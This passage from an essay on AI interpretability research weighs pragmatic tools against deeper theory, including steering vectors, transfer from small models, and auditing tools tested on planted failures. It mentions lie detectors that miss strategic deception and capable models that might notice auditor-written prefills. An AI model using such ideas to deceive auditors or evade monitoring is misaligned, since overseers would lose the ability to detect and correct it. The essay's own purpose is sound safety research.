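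If these estimates are right, researchers could study networks directly, without training a second network to untangle them. That would remove one of the largest obstacles on DeepMind's list. But as Cammarata acknowledges, the estimates depend on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Knowing what single neurons do is also not enough to explain a reply, which depends on a great many neurons acting together. And the 2 to 4 per cent that Cammarata does not yet understand could include the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

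### Must understanding come before dependable control?

The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows that a steering vector can be useful to people who understand very little about why it works, but not that the vector would work in other settings. A defender of theory would say that operators can predict where a vector will fail only if they can explain why it works. A pragmatist would instead test the vector in more settings.

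The two aims can also help each other. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. Making this prediction takes some knowledge of the model's mechanisms, but far less than a full account of the model would.

The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a balance won't last. Interpretability takes extra effort, but under the pragmatic approach it must compete with methods that only use a model's outputs. Work then survives by beating those methods, even if it explains nothing. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions can contain made-up thoughts and don't show which part of an activation led to them. The essay advises committing either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

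The choice between a theory and working tools seems too stark. Google DeepMind points out that a proxy task can measure understanding, for instance by asking researchers to uncover a hidden goal or predict the effect of an intervention. The essay is more convincing about incentives, because a correct explanation may take years to lead to a better tool. The DeepMind researchers concede that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They still expect more than enough researchers to choose basic science out of curiosity.

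Researchers also need to decide what an explanation should consist of. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that they lack a clear account of what the parts of a neural computation are. They speak of circuits, groups of components that carry out some function together, but have no settled way to say where one circuit ends and another begins, and better scores on a task would not give them one.

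A fair test would be to use a theory to predict, before any steering, which prompts a vector will fail on and how to correct the vector. If the corrected vector beat the best simple method on those prompts without causing more side effects, the pragmatists would have good reason to invest more in theory. Those who put understanding first should change their minds if vectors found by trial and error kept working for years, including on new models, in long conversations and when users tried to undo their effects.

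### Do results on small models carry over?

The DeepMind researchers are wary of toy models, and even of small language models such as GPT-2 Small. These are so unlike the most capable models that a researcher can easily spend months on a quirk that appears nowhere else. The DeepMind researchers allow exceptions, but expect anyone who studies such models to make a stronger case that the work is relevant.

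Cammarata's account of InceptionV1 supports this warning, although he is far more hopeful that networks can be understood. If he is right, a peculiarity of one early model helped convince much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and years of work on decomposing activations followed. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes before concluding that it stays legible as it grows.

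Simplex has a different reason to expect its results to carry over to large models. Its theory concerns the task of prediction, which is the same for a network with thousands of parameters as for one with trillions. The theory also implies that the loss of a model trained on many sources should fall as a power law as the text gets longer. Large language models do show power laws of this kind, but many processes can produce a power law, so this is weaker evidence than finding the predicted geometry would be.

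A sceptic would be persuaded if Simplex specified a shape in advance and then found it in a large model processing natural text. The shape would also have to be clearer than in an untrained network, and editing it would have to change later tokens as the theory predicts. The theory's supporters would have reason to worry if, in experiments with a planted variable, predictions came closer to ideal as models grew but linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs no better. The models would have to contain the information in some form, but the geometry found in small networks would be a poor guide to where it is.

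### Can a tool tested on known failures find unknown ones?

A method can succeed on a proxy task and still fail on the real problem. The DeepMind researchers give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It may score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The researchers recommend constantly looking for ways a proxy could differ from the real problem, but this helps only with differences someone can imagine.

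A tool can also work because current models don't resist it. Auditors sometimes write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. A more capable model might detect that it didn't write those words. Researchers can train a model to detect this and test whether the method still works, but this again tests a failure they thought of themselves.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provided some evidence by using the same tool on planted behaviours and in a real audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Independent checks can confirm the findings of such an audit, but they cannot reveal what it missed.

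Rare failures are a particular problem for any method that waits to see them. If a failure has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it passes N independent tests without a failure drops to 5 per cent when N is about 3/p. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a model that handles a billion requests would fail about 300,000 times. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use.

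Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, is trying to get around this. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, then use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of how the model behaves over a range of inputs, including its probability of catastrophic failure. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of failure, even if no test had produced one.

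A collection of tested tools can't give this kind of guarantee, which is the best argument for continuing ambitious research. But researchers still have to develop the main parts of the hoped-for pipeline. It could estimate how often a model does something that nobody has yet seen it do, but someone would still have to describe the inputs the model will meet and define what counts as a catastrophic failure.

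Researchers could test the idea on a network that fails about once in ten million runs, by estimating the failure rate from the network's structure and then running it billions of times to check. An accurate estimate that took far less computation than the runs would give pragmatists a strong reason to support this work. Repeated failure on small networks would be a strong reason to doubt that the method could work on large ones. Pragmatists could strengthen their own case by having one team develop an auditing tool and another plant failures of kinds the first had never considered. If the tool found those about as often as the familiar ones, its record on known failures would be much better evidence of how well it finds unknown ones.
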